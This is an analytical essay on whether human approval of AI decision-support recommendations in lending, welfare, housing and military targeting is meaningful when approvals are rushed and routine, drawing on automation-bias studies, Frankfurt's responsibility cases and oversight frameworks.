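# Whether human approval of AI decisions is meaningful when approvals are routine and rushed

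## What it means to approve an AI recommendation

Human approval of an AI recommendation means that a person, the approver, must agree, or at least not object, before an action proposed by software takes effect. The software, called a decision-support system, may recommend one action or rank several. Banks use this arrangement for loans, public agencies for welfare benefits, insurers for claims, software teams for code changes and, according to press reports, armies for choosing targets.

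Governments often require a person to take part in algorithmic decisions. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) cites a count of more than forty such policies in the United States. These requirements don't guarantee that the person's approval means anything. An approver who clears hundreds of recommendations a day, with seconds for each and "yes" as the easy answer, may have full authority to refuse but rarely be able to use it in practice.

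### From recommendation to action

*Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) gives the example of a loan application in which an AI system assesses the customer's credit and a bank employee then decides whether to lend.

Before an employee sees the software's output, the software has selected the data that count as relevant and drawn inferences from them. The output therefore already contains a series of automated decisions, according to *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) by the European Data Protection Supervisor, which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data. How much the software has decided depends on its type. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) distinguishes between systems that describe past data, those that predict outcomes and those that prescribe a course of action. A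 credit score is a prediction, but "Decline this application" is a prescription, which changes the employee's job from deciding to approving.

The employee then sees a summary, which might include a name, a score, a recommended answer and a line or two of reasons. The full file may be a few clicks away or unavailable. The reasons shown can mislead as well as help. The EDPS describes a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for patients in written case descriptions, some of which came with a machine recommendation and an explanation. When the recommendation was wrong and the explanation was thin but easy to read, the clinicians' accuracy dropped significantly.

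She can now accept the recommendation, reject or change it, or ask for more, such as another document, a colleague's opinion or a day to think. There is some evidence that AI advice makes people less inclined to ask for more. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) describes experiments in which participants could suspend judgement instead of giving an answer. They did so far less often when AI advice was available. Paying them for correct answers made them slightly more willing to suspend judgement, but the effect of the advice remained largely the same. In one of the experiments, with 853 participants, people could not choose whether to receive the advice, which is closer to office software that shows its recommendation first. The participants were not officials with a caseload, so applying the results to officials is a guess, though a plausible one.

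The last step is the action itself, such as sending a letter or transferring money. The final approval may also depend on several earlier ones. Nadibaidze and colleagues describe military targeting as a process that can include designating, identifying, analysing, tracking, vetting and approving a target, and armed forces could use decision-support systems at every stage.

### Approval steps and veto steps

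An approval step holds an action until a person says yes, whereas a veto step lets it go ahead unless a person stops it in time. These are adjacent levels on a scale of automation that SKYbrary, an aviation-safety reference site, reproduces for air traffic controllers. At level 5 the computer carries out its recommendation if the human approves, and at level 6 it acts by itself unless the human vetoes within a limited time.

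Military writers make the same distinction in different terms. *Cheap Drones, Expensive Lessons*, from the Jackson School of International Studies, describes a human as "in the loop" when humans approve the selection of targets and "on the loop" when they monitor the system and can intervene. Because usage varies (Crootof and colleagues count both as "in the loop"), it helps to ask what happens if the person does nothing.

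If an AI's actions need a person's approval and that person is ill, distracted or swamped, the queue grows and sooner or later somebody notices. If the actions go ahead unless the person vetoes them, the same lapse lets every action through, and the record may look just like that of a reviewer who studied each case and agreed. Requiring approval at least makes a person do something that others can ask about later, though the value of that approval depends on how carefully the person considered the case.

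### Three senses of being able to refuse

Organisations that use approvals will usually say that their approvers can refuse. That "can" has at least three meanings.

An overseer has the formal power to refuse if they have the authority and the technical means to say no, regardless of the conditions they work under. Some overseers lack even this power. In 2020 the British exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an External Advisory Group, but according to the EDPS the group had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm.

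The practical option to refuse is the formal power together with enough time, information and protection from penalty to use it. Poland's public employment service shows how far apart the two can be. Between 2014 and 2019 it ran an algorithm that sorted job seekers into three categories, which determined how much support they got. Client advisers had the authority to override a category. They also had excessive workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to override, the EDPS reports, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. (Where a manager prohibited them, one could say that the formal power had gone too.)

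The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) reads almost like a repair list for such an office. Its items include:

- a task description that explicitly mentions the possibility of overriding the system;
- authority to halt the whole system without risk of reprisal;
- a maximum workload for each shift;
- override buttons that are easy to reach.

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) summarises a more abstract account by Sterz and colleagues. On their account, an overseer is effective if and only if she has the means to intervene, knows enough to recognise a risk, is in command of herself (not exhausted or drunk) and is motivated to do the job properly. Formal power gives her at most the means to intervene.

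In another review task, Faas and colleagues gave specialists in psychology and computer science 20 minutes to check an AI model's grading of two exercises with 41 student answers each, which is less than 15 seconds an answer. Many participants tried to check every test and found this ineffective and frustrating. The workshops were about designing better screens, so we can't tell from them how many wrong grades reviewers miss at that pace.

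The moral option to refuse is the freedom to decline on grounds of conscience, even where the law permits the action. The idea has been worked out mainly for war, where a soldier may be legally entitled to shoot and decide not to. A commentary from Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI values such choices because they preserve a human capacity to depart from what the law permits, and it ties the erosion of that capacity to human dignity. Shany and Shereshevsky (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, argue against autonomous weapons even assuming the weapons would follow the rules of war better than people do. Office decisions can also involve actions that the law permits but doesn't require. A landlord may evict a tenant and an agency may claw back an overpayment, but sometimes the decent thing is not to do so.

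In an invented case, Anna works at a city housing office and has the first ability but not the other two. The office uses software to pick out tenants whose arrears justify ending the lease. For each tenant, Anna sees a name, a sum and the recommendation "Terminate", and she can click "Reject". But she has ninety cases to clear by noon, has no access to the tenants' letters, and must defend every rejection in writing to her manager. She recognises one tenant, whose daughter is in hospital, and thinks it would be wrong to evict him now, although the rules plainly allow it. The rejection form offers only two grounds, "data error" and "wrong tenant", and neither fits her reason.

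Anna has full formal power, but she has no practical option because she lacks the time, the information and the protection to use the button. She also lacks the moral option, because the form has no place for her reason and she would have to lie by ticking "data error". Having an hour for each file and a kinder manager would not change that.

### Automation bias and rubber stamps

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output even when available evidence contradicts it. The EDPS cites a 2023 study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with scores suggested by an AI system. Their accuracy fell significantly when the suggested score was wrong, and experienced radiologists were also affected. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review, links the bias to errors of commission, in which a person acts on a wrong recommendation, and errors of omission,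 in which a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it. For example, an approver might pay a fraudulent claim because the software failed to flag the fraud. The review also covers complacency, in which people monitor the machine less closely when other tasks compete for their attention. Complacency affects experts as well as beginners, and simple practice does not overcome it.

A rubber stamp is an approval given without an independent judgement of the case. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* repeats a warning that people may rubber-stamp decisions prepared by an algorithm because they lack the time, context or skills to judge the individual case. It adds that some may follow the computer to reduce their responsibility.

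A reviewer can rubber-stamp a recommendation without trusting the system that made it. A clerk may think the software is poor but accept its output because rejections bring trouble, which is rubber-stamping without automation bias. A radiologist may show automation bias without rubber-stamping if she studies an image carefully but still lets a wrong score influence her reading. The remedies differ, since training on bias will do little for the clerk and extra time may not prevent the radiologist's error. Frequent agreement with the system doesn't prove either problem, because a good system will mostly be right.

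In the EDPS's view, if a person accepts an output mainly because an automated system produced it, the process is in effect automated, whatever the organisation calls it.

### What an approval is for

Crootof and colleagues list nine reasons for putting a person in the loop, some less worthy than others. A person may be there to slow a system down, to preserve a job, or to show that some action was taken. Arguments about refusal are mostly about three purposes: catching errors, keeping someone accountable, and respecting the person affected.

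The most obvious purpose of human approval is to catch errors. Michigan's unemployment agency ran a system called MIDAS that accused people of fraud, sent questionnaires to mailboxes that often went unread and, if no reply came, began to take money from wages and tax refunds. An audit cited by Crootof and colleagues found that 93% of the fully automated accusations were wrong, compared with 44% of those a human had reviewed. The reviewed cases may have differed from the rest, so the reviewers may not account for the whole drop, and a 44% error rate is still a disgrace. People are also poor at correcting a bias that suits their employer. The EDPS reports experiments in which 1,400 hiring and lending professionals were no more likely to follow a fair system's recommendations than an unfair one's, and tended to put their company's interests before fairness.

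Answerability is harder to get right. Crootof and colleagues think it may be legitimate to hold the approver responsible if she has the "power, information, judgment, and time" to make the final decision. Without these, she may become what the researcher M.C. Elish calls a moral crumple zone, taking the blame and shielding the system and the people who designed and bought it, much as part of a car absorbs the force of a crash. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) warns of the opposite failure, in which leaders may use computation, confidence scores and procedural checks as moral insulation, so that violence feels technically authorised and nobody feels responsible for it. The paper attributes any gap in accountability to the choices of institutions, not to the technology.

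*Humans in the Loop* describes a strong and a weak version of the idea that human involvement respects the person affected by a decision. In the strong version, a decision becomes more humane simply because a human takes part in it. In the weak version, which Crootof and colleagues find more palatable, the human has to do something for the person concerned, such as consider her circumstances, give reasons or let her contest the result. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) goes further, arguing that even sound judgement by a caseworker or physician is not enough if the person subject to it has no room to understand, question and reshape the decision. A writer on the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) blog objects to autonomous weapons because lives can end without anyone grasping the weight of the decision. An approver who reads only a summary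 may also fail to grasp that weight.

Whether an approval is meaningful depends partly on what the organisation wanted it for, because an approval can serve one purpose and fail another. A caseworker who hears a claimant out and explains everything, but passes on a mistaken score, has treated the claimant with respect without catching the error. A reviewer who quietly corrects thousands of scores catches many errors, but the people being scored never learn that anyone looked. Logging the approver's name gives the public somebody to blame, whether or not that person could have prevented the harm. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) calls this "scapegoating" and recommends that lawmakers avoid it.

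### Three views of what makes an approval count

One view is that an approval is the person's own decision if they had the authority and the means to say no. A rival view is that a rushed approval is not a decision, because the approver has become part of the machine. This view draws on work such as *Crimes of Dispassion*, which raises concerns about fast, systematised killing. Crootof and colleagues favour a third view, that control belongs to the whole process, including those who design the system, buy it and set the working conditions, rather than to the single approver.

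The disagreement is partly about facts, such as how little time is too little, whether it matters if approval is the default on the screen, and whether anyone can exercise judgement on the four-hundredth case of the day with a target to meet. It is also about blame, including what an approver must know before a wrongful approval is her fault and how obvious a wrong must be before she has a duty to refuse. Courts and regulators can't wait for philosophers to settle these questions, so they have had to devise their own tests for telling a real review from a formality.

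## The view that a formal power to refuse is enough

If a formal power to refuse is enough to make approval meaningful, even a hasty or lazy approval is the approver's own decision. Organisations rely on this view whenever they respond to criticism of their software by pointing to the human who signs off, as the Israeli army has done over its targeting systems.

Shany and Shereshevsky, two law professors, give the most careful defence of this view in an article against autonomous weapons. They define an autonomous weapon as one that selects and attacks targets without further human involvement, such as a drone that circles over a battlefield, finds a target by algorithm and fires. They object to such a drone even if its use breaks no laws of war. But they don't extend this objection to software that recommends targets to a person, because she can still refuse, however heavily she relies on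 the software.

A summary for Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI argues that even constrained choices "could suffice" to meet its concern about dignity, but accepts that such choices might fall short of the emerging standard of "meaningful human control". This is a narrower claim than the view that a formal power to refuse is enough for every purpose.

### From a permission to a freedom

The argument has four steps:

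1. The laws of war permit soldiers to attack lawful targets but never require it.
2. The freedom to hold fire when the law would allow a shot is part of human dignity.
3. A person who may reject a machine's recommendation keeps that freedom.
4. So a person who chooses to defer to the machine can be exercising her agency, not losing it.

Shany and Shereshevsky regard it as uncontested that the laws of war forbid some attacks and allow others but impose no general duty to attack. A soldier who lets a lawful target go breaks none of these laws, though her own army may punish her for disobeying an order. The Oxford summary describes the law as a ceiling on the harm that armies may do. The harm they actually do may be well below that ceiling because people keep deciding not to make attacks that they could lawfully make. A weapon that attacked every lawful target it found would raise the harm to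 the ceiling.

The step about dignity is easier to dispute. Shany and Shereshevsky borrow from the philosopher Joseph Raz the idea that an autonomous person is part author of his own life. A soldier who can decline to shoot is still an author in this sense, even in battle, while a soldier replaced by a machine decides nothing. The person targeted also has a stake in the soldier's power to refuse, because it lets him hope that he may be spared.

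Critics doubt that dignity can support this argument. *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity* points out that opponents of these weapons disagree about what dignity is. They have also struggled to name a property that all autonomous weapons have, that no other weapons have, and that always conflicts with dignity. Defense One's *Do Killer Robots Violate Human Rights?* (2015) objects more bluntly that nobody expects a bullet or a guided missile to respect the person it hits, yet both are legal. It suggests that if somebody has to reflect morally, perhaps the designers could do it.

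Shany and Shereshevsky take this argument seriously. They ask what separates a soldier's decision to make a lawful attack from a programmer's decision to write the same attack into software. They answer that the soldier can change her mind, for any reason or none, until she pulls the trigger. One could add that the programmer finishes her work before there is any particular person to spare.

Shany and Shereshevsky also avoid resting the case on compassion, although they have some sympathy with that argument. The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller has objected that soldiers feel anger and cruelty too. Anyone who defends human feeling in war has to count the people those feelings kill. So Shany and Shereshevsky place the value in the choice itself, whatever the person's motive.

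### The soldiers who did not shoot

Orwell (1943) gives a clear example of the freedom to hold fire in *Looking back on the Spanish war*, which recalls his time in a Republican militia. He and another man had gone out at night to snipe at the Fascist trenches outside Huesca, and were still in a ditch nearby when daylight came. As aeroplanes from their own side came over, a man jumped out of the enemy trench and ran along the top of it, half-dressed and holding up his trousers. Orwell wrote that he had come to shoot Fascists, but a man holding up his trousers is "visibly a fellow-creature", and he did not fire.

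The philosopher Michael Walzer, whom Shany and Shereshevsky quote at length, included this story among five about "naked soldiers", enemies who were seen bathing, smoking or enjoying the sun and were deliberately spared. The rules of war allowed the shot in each case. Walzer still thought the refusals were central to those rules, because granting that a man has a right to life means recognising him as a fellow creature. Shany and Shereshevsky draw the more limited conclusion that war is not a closed system as long as the people in it can step out of their roles.

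The quotation omits one clause, in which Orwell admits that he was "thinking chiefly about getting back to our trench" while the enemy watched the planes. The omission doesn't weaken the argument, which doesn't require a noble motive, but the clause does show how easy it was to refuse. A shot might have drawn attention to two men with two hundred yards of flat ground behind them, so holding fire was both merciful and safer. An approver with a queue to clear is in the opposite position, because refusing slows her down. Orwell thought the incident demonstrated nothing very much, because such things happen all the time in all wars. If he was right that they do, replacing soldiers with machines would remove a great many reprieves.

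In *What's So Bad About Killer Robots?*, the political philosopher Alex Leveringhaus (2016) argues that it is wrong to replace human agency in war with artificial agency. In the passage that Shany and Shereshevsky quote, the machine lacks the ability to do otherwise, which here means not to shoot. It can't pity the man in front of it and put down its gun. In a survey, Leveringhaus (2022) lists this loss of agency separately from the argument about dignity, whereas Shany and Shereshevsky treat agency as a component of dignity.

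The third writer they build on is Christof Heyns, a former UN Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial executions. Heyns (2017) argues that the rights to life and dignity rule out full autonomy in the use of force, even where human rights considerations might seem to favour the machines. He wanted to preserve the moment when a soldier sees that an attack is lawful but awful and holds back. Machines that use force to the full extent of the law will kill people whom a soldier would have spared.

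### Deferring to a machine under pressure

Shany and Shereshevsky then have to extend the argument from a soldier with a rifle to a person reading a recommendation on a screen. They imagine software that shows a commander where in a residential building the enemy stores weapons and reports with certainty that no civilians are there. How likely is she to question it in the middle of heavy fighting?

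They assume that she will defer, but call this assumption questionable because the experiments they cite had mixed results. Horowitz and Kahn gave members of the public a surveillance task and found that they trusted highly trained people over highly trained AI, but less-trained AI over less-trained people. Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg found that national security experts were less willing to start military action when AI, rather than human analysts, had done the intelligence analysis. These results don't fit the idea that people simply obey the machine, but neither experiment tested a commander under fire.

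Suppose, then, that the commander does defer. She presumably thinks that the software is better than she is at telling lawful targets from unlawful ones. That is a belief about accuracy, and it leaves open whether to attack a target that is lawful. She can accept every word of the recommendation and still not order the strike. People also use their freedom to hand questions to others all the time. A patient who tells her surgeon to do whatever seems best has made a choice about her treatment. (The comparison flatters the commander a little, since the patient is risking her own body.)

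Shany and Shereshevsky consider human control present if an operator can intervene in the targeting decision at some point during the engagement. This standard would cover an operator who can only veto an attack as well as one whose approval is required.

Proponents of this view say they are concerned with "the formal ability to choose", not with how free the choice is from outside influence. They point out that soldiers in battle already act under fear, hierarchy and pressure from comrades, who sometimes push them to break the law. Courts still convict soldiers of war crimes, and an order from above does not always excuse them. If we think a frightened nineteen-year-old soldier has enough agency to go to prison for what he did, it is hard to see why an officer approving AI decisions at a screen has too little for her approval to count.

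This is the strongest part of the case, and it refutes the idea that any serious pressure leaves a person with no more choice than a machine part. But it proves less about approvals than it seems to. A soldier who shoots prisoners knows what he is doing, and the law requires him to resist the pressure on his will. An approver clearing a list may be under much milder pressure but know almost nothing about what she is approving, and courage doesn't make up for missing information. The kind of refusal also differs. Criminal law requires the soldier to avoid a wrong that it has already defined. Shany and Shereshevsky value the approver's freedom to spare someone whom she could lawfully kill, and for that she has to notice something about him that no rule requires her to look for.

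### Frankfurt's case of the man with no alternative

The argument so far rests on the assumption that the power to do otherwise matters. In *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*, Frankfurt (1969) rejected what he called the principle of alternate possibilities, which holds that a person is morally responsible for an action only if he could have done otherwise.

In Frankfurt's counterexample, Black wants Jones to do something but prefers not to intervene unless he has to. If he sees that Jones is about to decide against it, he will make Jones do it through a threat, a potion or direct interference with Jones's brain. Jones decides for his own reasons to do what Black wants, so Black does nothing. Jones could not have avoided the action, yet he seems just as responsible as if Black had never existed, because Black played no part in what he did. Frankfurt notes that a machine could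 take Black's place.

Software could play the role of Black in an office. Suppose that Anna's housing office has set its software to reverse any "Reject" she enters, and that nobody has told her. She gets hold of a tenant's file, reads it, decides that the eviction is right and clicks to approve. It would be odd to excuse her just because a rejection would have failed. The example therefore gives some support to defenders of routine approvals, who can answer that an approval may be a person's own even if she had no effective way to refuse.

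But Frankfurt's argument also removes the reason to care about the reject button. If he is right, Jones is responsible because of why he acted, whether or not he could have done otherwise. Anna is responsible in the same way, because she read the file and reached a view. If she had clicked without reading, nothing in the example would make the approval hers.

An earlier case in the same paper is a bigger problem for the formal view. Jones has already decided to do something when someone threatens him with a terrible penalty if he doesn't. The threat "stampedes" him. He forgets his own decision and acts from fear alone, and Frankfurt thinks we can hardly hold him responsible for the action. Nothing physically prevented him from defying the threat and taking the penalty, so he had a formal power to refuse, but it wasn't enough to make him responsible. A clerk who worries about her monthly figures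 is far from that state, so the case doesn't excuse her. It does show that a defender of the formal view has to take at least extreme pressure into account.

Frankfurt was also writing about blame, which leaves out the people a decision affects. If someone like Black stood behind every commander and made sure that each attack went ahead, willing commanders would be fully responsible, but their targets would have no hope of being spared. Shany and Shereshevsky could not accept such an arrangement.

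Philosophers still argue over whether the example works. *Responsibility and the Ability to Do Otherwise* sets out one reply, that Black's method needs some early sign to react to, such as a moment of hesitation, and it was up to Jones whether to give it, so he kept a thin alternative, a "flicker of freedom". David Widerker and Robert Kane raised objections that *Rescuing Frankfurt-style cases* (1998) tries to avoid with a new example. *Freedom, Foreknowledge, and the Principle of Alternate Possibilities* dismisses the original example as a bad argument, even though its author agrees with the position the example was meant to support, that freedom is compatible with determinism. A working reject button gives a reviewer more than a flicker of freedom, because pressing it changes what happens.

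### Accuracy and the duty to get it right

Shany and Shereshevsky set aside accuracy and verification by assuming that the software applies the core rules of war at least as well as people do. They accept that the legality of real systems mostly depends on whether that assumption is true. This is a fair way to isolate a question of principle, but it also removes the situation in which most people want an approver to refuse.

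Suppose, in the weapons store example, that a family is in the building after all. The commander's freedom to spare a lawful target does not help her, because the attack may not be lawful and she does not know that anything is wrong. She would have refused had she known. Her choice to defer to the software was reasonable if she had grounds for thinking it reliable. Without such grounds, she was gambling with other people's lives, and her formal power to refuse did not reduce the risk to them.

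The argument also applies poorly where the law leaves officials no room for mercy. A landlord has something like the freedom to hold fire, but a benefits officer usually has to pay a claimant who meets the conditions. If software wrongly recommends refusing the claim, the officer has to find the mistake, and an argument about the freedom to go beyond the law does not help her do that.

### Whether hope survives when nobody considers the case

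The view runs into difficulty even if the software makes no mistakes. If a system lists 500 lawful targets, a commander who approves every one does as much harm as an autonomous weapon that attacks them all, which is the most the law allows. Shany and Shereshevsky object to autonomous weapons partly because these would close the gap between what the law allows and what armies do. A power to refuse that nobody uses doesn't prevent this. They note that target-finding software can multiply the number of targets, and they warn of escalation if nothing stops an army from attacking them all. This part of their objection seems to apply also to commanders who approve every target, though they do not say so.

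Shany and Shereshevsky hold that the man on line 212 has not lost all hope, because a human being can still override the recommendation. But suppose the reviewer sees only a reference number and a score, and clicks to approve. She never sees anything that might have moved her, such as a man clutching his trousers. He may still hope if he doesn't know how the approvals work, but he could also hope under an autonomous drone if he believed a pilot was flying it. Shany and Shereshevsky can't be content with that, since they object to autonomous weapons on the grounds that nobody facing one can *reasonably* believe in a different outcome. For the man's hope to be reasonable, there must be a real chance that the reviewer will override the recommendation.

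An approver might refuse on a whim, and Shany and Shereshevsky expressly count whims. But engineers could build a drone that spared one target in a thousand at random, which would give a target similar odds of survival. Shany and Shereshevsky concede that a machine able to hold back would weaken their case. They are less sure that it would answer their point about agency, because the restraint would itself come from a program. The natural reason to value a person's whim above a machine's random choice is Leveringhaus's, that people relate to one another as machines do not and may take pity. But an approver who never learns anything about the target can't take pity on him. The argument therefore appears to need an approver who looks at the case as well as having the power to refuse.

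The best reply concedes that a refusal is unlikely but holds that the possibility of one still matters. Heyns complained that a machine's target has "no avenue, futile or not, of appealing to the humanity of the enemy". The words "futile or not" imply that an appeal can be worth having even if it will fail. A prisoner may petition a governor who has turned down every petition so far. His chances are terrible, but she could still say yes, because she may read his petition differently. An approver can likewise stop at any line, demand the file or refuse to go on. A defender can add that if approvers don't use this power, we should blame them or their employers rather than pretend the power isn't there. Telling approvers that their "yes" is not a decision also gives them an excuse.

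This is a good reason to prefer an approver to no approver, and it explains why Shany and Shereshevsky draw their line at full autonomy. It is less convincing as a defense of any particular approval. The governor can read the prisoner's plea in the petition in front of her, but Anna's screen shows nothing like it. She thought of sparing one tenant only because she happened to know about his daughter. She could have pressed the same button for the other eighty-nine, but she knew of no reason to.

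## The view that a rushed approval is not a decision

On the opposing view, Anna decided one case that morning and merely processed the other eighty-nine. Nobody forced her to click "Approve" each time, but to decide about a tenant, she had to be open to changing her answer because of something about that tenant. If a stranger with the same arrears had been on line 40 instead, she would have clicked the same way. She decided to clear the line without considering whether the man should lose his home.

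Critics of rushed approvals mostly complain that the approver has nothing to base a judgment on. This argument doesn't rely on pressure, so Shany and Shereshevsky's point about soldiers under fire doesn't answer it.

### How moral restraint wears away

*Inhuman-in-the-loop* (Renic and Schwarz, 2023) discusses Gospel, a system that the Israeli army reportedly used to produce targets in Gaza. Gospel is not an autonomous weapon, because people make the final decision to strike, but Renic and Schwarz think this should not reassure anyone. The operators are unlikely to know what data the system has, how its success rate was measured or how the latest update affected its accuracy. People who work with a machine under time pressure also tend to prefer action to inaction.

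To explain what such work does to people, they turn to Herbert Kelman, who in 1973 described three processes that weaken the ordinary inhibition against killing:

- **Authorisation.** A person defers to an authority and takes part in an action "without really making a decision".
- **Routinisation.** The work leaves few occasions on which a moral question could come up, and keeps the worker's mind on the details of the task instead of its meaning.
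- **Dehumanisation.** The victims lose their human standing in the eyes of those who harm them, who may be degraded by it themselves.

Kelman was explaining massacres, in which he thought hostility towards the victims, often racial, played a large part, whereas Anna has nothing against her tenants. Authorisation also fits her office awkwardly, because software holds no rank, although the manager who installed it does. Routinisation fits much better because it requires no ill will. Working through a queue with one obvious button is almost a textbook case of work that leaves no room for moral questions.

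Renic and Schwarz infer these effects from Kelman's theory and press reports, and offer no measurements of operators. *Lethal Autonomous Weapons and the Rise of Violence Without Moral Restraints* (2026) uses the same theory to explain moral deskilling, in which people lose the ability to make moral judgements because they stop making them. This harm would be slower and harder to detect than a single bad approval.

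### No time to check the target

Bo and Dorsey (2024), in *The 'Need' for Speed*, add an argument based on the laws of war, which require those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military one. Yet an Israeli official told +972 Magazine that his team had no time to "delve deep into the target" and that its performance depended on how many targets it produced. Someone working that way can't do the checking the law requires. Bo and Dorsey conclude that speed, scale and complex data processing may make human judgement impossible or meaningless, even if every recommendation goes to a person first.

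They cite reports that the army used to produce about 50 targets a year and that Gospel can produce more than 100 a day. They also cite a reported accuracy of 90%. If that figure is right, a list of a hundred contains about ten people or objects that are not lawful targets, and an approver who can't investigate has no way of telling which ten. (The figures come from journalists and their sources, so they may be off.)

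Armies want speed because they hope to complete a cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting before the enemy does. Bo and Dorsey report criticism that this model suits settings such as air-to-air combat but translates badly to fighting in cities. They prefer "tactical patience", which means holding back in order to see more and develop more options. If they are right, the hurry is often the organisation's choice rather than a necessity. A housing office has even less reason to rush, since a case about arrears can wait a few days.

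### An approval that reassures the public

In February 2026 the AI company Anthropic refused to let its language models be used in fully autonomous weapons, which escalated a dispute with the US Department of Defense. In her April 2026 article *Beyond Anthropic's Red Line*, Villar accepts that this line may have ethical value, but she worries that it makes the presence of an authorising human look like the main safeguard.

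Villar, a doctoral researcher in international law, separates control from judgement. An operator has control if she can intervene in time, and she exercises judgement if she weighs the target's current circumstances against the law. For instance, a civilian who takes a direct part in fighting loses legal protection only while doing so. To tell whether he is doing so, someone has to understand what is happening around him, and a score doesn't provide that understanding.

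Villar objects to software that selects which features count as relevant and delivers a finished target profile, but not to software that displays information and leaves the operator to work out who may be a lawful target. She calls authorising a finished profile a mere "nominal input". The public sees a human in the process and assumes that somebody is taking care to spare civilians. Villar calls the resulting legitimacy illusory, because the operator cannot take that care.

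She seems right about the false reassurance, but two of her claims go too far. The first is that a finished profile prevents judgement. An operator who can open the underlying footage and has an hour to watch it may judge a profile perfectly well, so the operator's ability to check the evidence matters more than the form of the recommendation. The second is that the turn to decision-support systems is an attempt to win legitimacy for controversial weapons. Bo and Dorsey's explanation, that armies want speed, is simpler and doesn't assume any pretence.

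### Four conditions for effective oversight

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) set out four conditions for effective human oversight: causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. They assume that the main purpose of oversight is to reduce risk.

Suppose it is 11:40 and Anna has thirty files to clear by noon, which leaves forty seconds for each. The next file is for Mr Haddad, who is three months behind on his rent, and the recommendation is "Terminate". He fell behind because the city paid his housing benefit late, as he explained in a letter that Anna can't open. She clicks "Approve" after fifteen seconds.

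**Causal power** is the power to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. Anna has it because Mr Haddad keeps his lease for now if she clicks "Reject". Sterz and colleagues contrast real options with "pseudo-options", such as a broken stop button or a workplace that ignores the overseer's actions by default. An unattractive option can still be real. Anna's button works, even though having to defend a rejection in writing makes it unpleasant to use.

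**Epistemic access** means knowing enough about the decision situation to do the overseer's job, which includes recognising a risk and knowing what would avert it. The overseer may still be unsure of many other things. This is what Anna lacks, because the one fact that matters is in the letter, and nothing on her screen indicates that there is a letter worth reading. The screen may also bias her, since Sterz and colleagues warn that people who see a system's output first tend to notice whatever fits it.

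**Self-control** means that Anna can choose any available course of action and follow through. Severe lack of sleep can remove it, and so can a job so dull that a normal person's mind wanders. Anna probably has self-control, because she is tired but awake and could stop if she chose to.

**Fitting intentions** are intentions that suit the role. In this case, Anna should intend to protect tenants from wrongful eviction while treating the landlord fairly. She means well, but Sterz and colleagues think that people who must file a report after an override may let a doubtful output stand if they expect to have trouble justifying the override. If Anna has started to avoid rejections for that reason, her intentions no longer quite fit her job.

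Failing one condition is enough to make Anna's oversight ineffective. It also affects whether we can hold her responsible, because Sterz and colleagues argue that the first three conditions together amount to moral responsibility. On their account, Anna was not morally responsible for preventing Mr Haddad's eviction, even though her name is next to it in the record.

### A fair opportunity to avoid wrongdoing

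Philosophers of criminal law have reached a similar position by studying excuses. Brink and Nelkin (2013), in *Fairness and the Architecture of Responsibility*, argue that we may blame someone for a wrong only if she had a fair opportunity to avoid it. A fair opportunity requires normative competence, the capacity to recognise reasons for and against an action and to act on them. It also requires situational control, which means that nothing outside her deprived her of the chance to use that capacity. Insanity is an excuse because it damages competence, while duress is an excuse because someone else's threat takes away control, even if the person threatened is sane.

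Their examples also include a person who fails to see someone in need because the light is too poor. The obstacle lies wholly in his surroundings, not in his capacities. Anna is much like him. She is a competent adult who would have recognised a late benefit payment as a reason to stop, but the office gave her no way to see it.

For Brink and Nelkin, blame depends on whether a person *has* these capacities, even if she doesn't use them. If blame required using them, nobody could blame a weak-willed person, who by definition fails to act on reasons she could have acted on. So on their theory, a clerk who has the letter open in another window and can't be bothered to read it has no excuse.

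The theory may be weaker on ignorance, and rushed approvers usually act in ignorance. Husak (2025), in *Is Fair Opportunity a Comprehensive Theory of Responsibility?*, objects that Brink's version can't explain why it matters morally that someone doesn't know they are doing wrong. Mr Haddad's case doesn't depend on this dispute, because Anna lacked both the knowledge and a fair chance to get it. It matters more for an approver who could have found out but had no idea that she needed to.

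### The moral crumple zone

If people blame Anna anyway, she is in what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, where the blame falls on the person nearest to the accident, however little control that person had over it.

One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water escaped through it. The operators thought the valve was shut because a light on the control panel had gone out, but this showed only that the control system had sent the signal to shut it. Other readings led them to believe that the reactor had too much water, so they cut back the emergency supply, and part of the core melted. Much of the blame fell on the operators for cutting back the water, although the plant's designers had chosen what the panel could show them.

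Anna's screen has the same defect as that light, because "Terminate" shows her the software's conclusion and nothing about Mr Haddad. If a newspaper reports his story, the city can truthfully reply that a staff member reviewed and approved the eviction.

People in this position may not feel responsible for the result. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people watched ten videos of a delivery drone that ran into trouble on every flight. They had up to seven seconds to pick one of six actions or reject them all. A simulated AI greyed out some actions as unsafe, and one group could select only one action, so their screen was much like an approval screen. On the last flight, every action led to a crash.

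Participants with a single action felt less responsible for the crash than those with two, four or six, and those three groups did not differ significantly. They had also done better on the earlier flights, because the AI never removed the right action. They rejected its suggestion in only 22 of about 700 decisions. The result suggests how an organisation could end up with an approver who feels that the machine made the choice, while its records show that she did. It doesn't show that approvers in general feel little responsibility, because the participants weren't trained overseers and no real drone was at risk. Rejecting everything also could not save the drone, whereas a rejection from Anna would keep Mr Haddad in his home.

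Faas and colleagues warn that designers may be tempted to add pseudo-choices, which give people something to click but no real influence. They agree with Sterz and colleagues that such oversight should not satisfy a legal requirement for human oversight.

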